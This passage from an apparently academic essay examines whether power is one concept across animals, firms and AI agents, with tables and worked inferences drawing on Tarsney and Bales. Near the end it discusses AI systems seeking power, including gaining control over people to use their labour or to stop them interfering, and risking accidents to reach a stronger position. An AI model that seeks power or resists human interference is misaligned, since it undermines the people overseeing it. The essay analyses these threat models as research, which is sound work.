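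Suppose an agent values its present position at 60, a more powerful position at 80 and a serious accident at 0. It can try to reach the more powerful position, with a probability *p* of an accident on the way. Trying is worth (1 − *p*) × 80, which is more than 60 if *p* is below 25 percent. If the agent valued the more powerful position at only 61, it would accept a risk of at most about 1.6 percent.

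So Tarsney's reply does show that the claim that agents value power isn't empty. But we can't tell from his result whether the agent will accept a 25 percent risk or a 1.6 percent risk, because that depends on its goals. Tarsney adds that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself, in which case it could refuse even a safe opportunity. He thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should consider an attraction to power just as likely as an aversion. However, we usually know a little about the preferences of agents that people have trained.

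### The wider the definition, the less it predicts

The definitions trade coverage against prediction.

| Power means | Where it applies | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to pursue one's own ends at no cost | Anything with ends | Nothing about what an agent will gather |
| Whatever helps many kinds of agent with many objectives | Animals, people, organizations and AI agents with objectives | Agents have some reason to gather it, if the cost is low enough |
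| More options, by inclusion | Any two situations where one offers everything the other does | A random agent is more likely to choose the better one, but few real choices are like this |
| Resource-holding potential | Animals that fight over resources | Who wins and how long the fight lasts, given what each has to gain |
| Lerner index | Firms that sell things | How far a firm's price is above its marginal cost |

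The trade-off between breadth and prediction is not logically necessary. The definition of mass covers both whales and lorries and still allows exact predictions. But mass is a quantity that appears in physical laws, while the wide definitions of power describe a role and leave open what fills it. To predict how an animal or a firm will behave, we need to know about its weapons or its customers, and those details limit the prediction to one field. Hardness tests have a similar limit, since an engineer can convert results from one test to another only after choosing a class of materials.

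### Which comparisons survive

People make four kinds of claim when they compare power across fields. They can claim that two situations share a *structure*, meaning that their parts are related in the same way, for example that a supplier loses power when a rival appears. They can claim a *direction*, meaning that more of one thing tends to produce more of another. They can also give a *ranking* of which of two agents has more power, or an *amount* for how much more.

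| If power is | Structure | Direction | Ranking | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quantity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its scale allows ratios or differences |
| One role | Yes, if it follows from the role | Yes, other things being equal | Only within a field, or where inclusion applies | No |
| Several related notions | Yes, for one notion at a time | Only for the same notion | Only for the same notion, usually within a field | Only where that notion has a unit, such as money |
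| Only a shared word | As a suggestion to check | No | No | No |

The row for several notions still allows some comparisons. A vervet monkey that can open a food container and a firm with no competitors both have bargaining power, so we can compare them even if dominance is a different notion. But we can't say which has more, since one receives grooming and the other receives dollars. This is partly why Bales avoids saying that power is *zero-sum*, since we would need a common measure to show that one side's gains equal the other's losses.

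Here is an inference across fields that works, whether power is one role or several notions:

1. If people can get the same service elsewhere, they won't give up more for it than the alternative would cost them.
2. An online shop has one AI agent that can update its prices, and a second agent that does the job equally well becomes available from another company at a lower price.
3. Therefore, the most the shop will pay for the first agent goes down, unless the two companies collude.

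The conclusion follows from the premises without any evidence about monkeys. That evidence is still useful, because the first premise sounds like a rule for people who compare prices, yet the vervets groomed the first provider less without any prices to compare. The conclusion concerns only the direction of the change, and the vervet evidence doesn't show how much less the shop will pay.

By contrast, this inference doesn't work:

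1. When one baboon gains power, another loses it.
2. An AI agent that gets more computing time gains power.
3. Therefore, somebody loses power when an AI agent gets more computing time.

The first premise is about rank, or power *over* others, while the second is about power *to* do things, which everyone can gain at once. Bales finds the same mistake in a simple argument that AI systems must disempower humanity as they gain power.

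The conclusion requires another premise, for example that the computing time comes from a fixed supply, so somebody else will have less of it. Tarsney suggests that power is at least partly a matter of rivalry when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Bales suggests that an AI system might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them interfering. He adds that a much more capable system might have no use for human labour and little to lose from human interference, and would then have less reason to control anyone.
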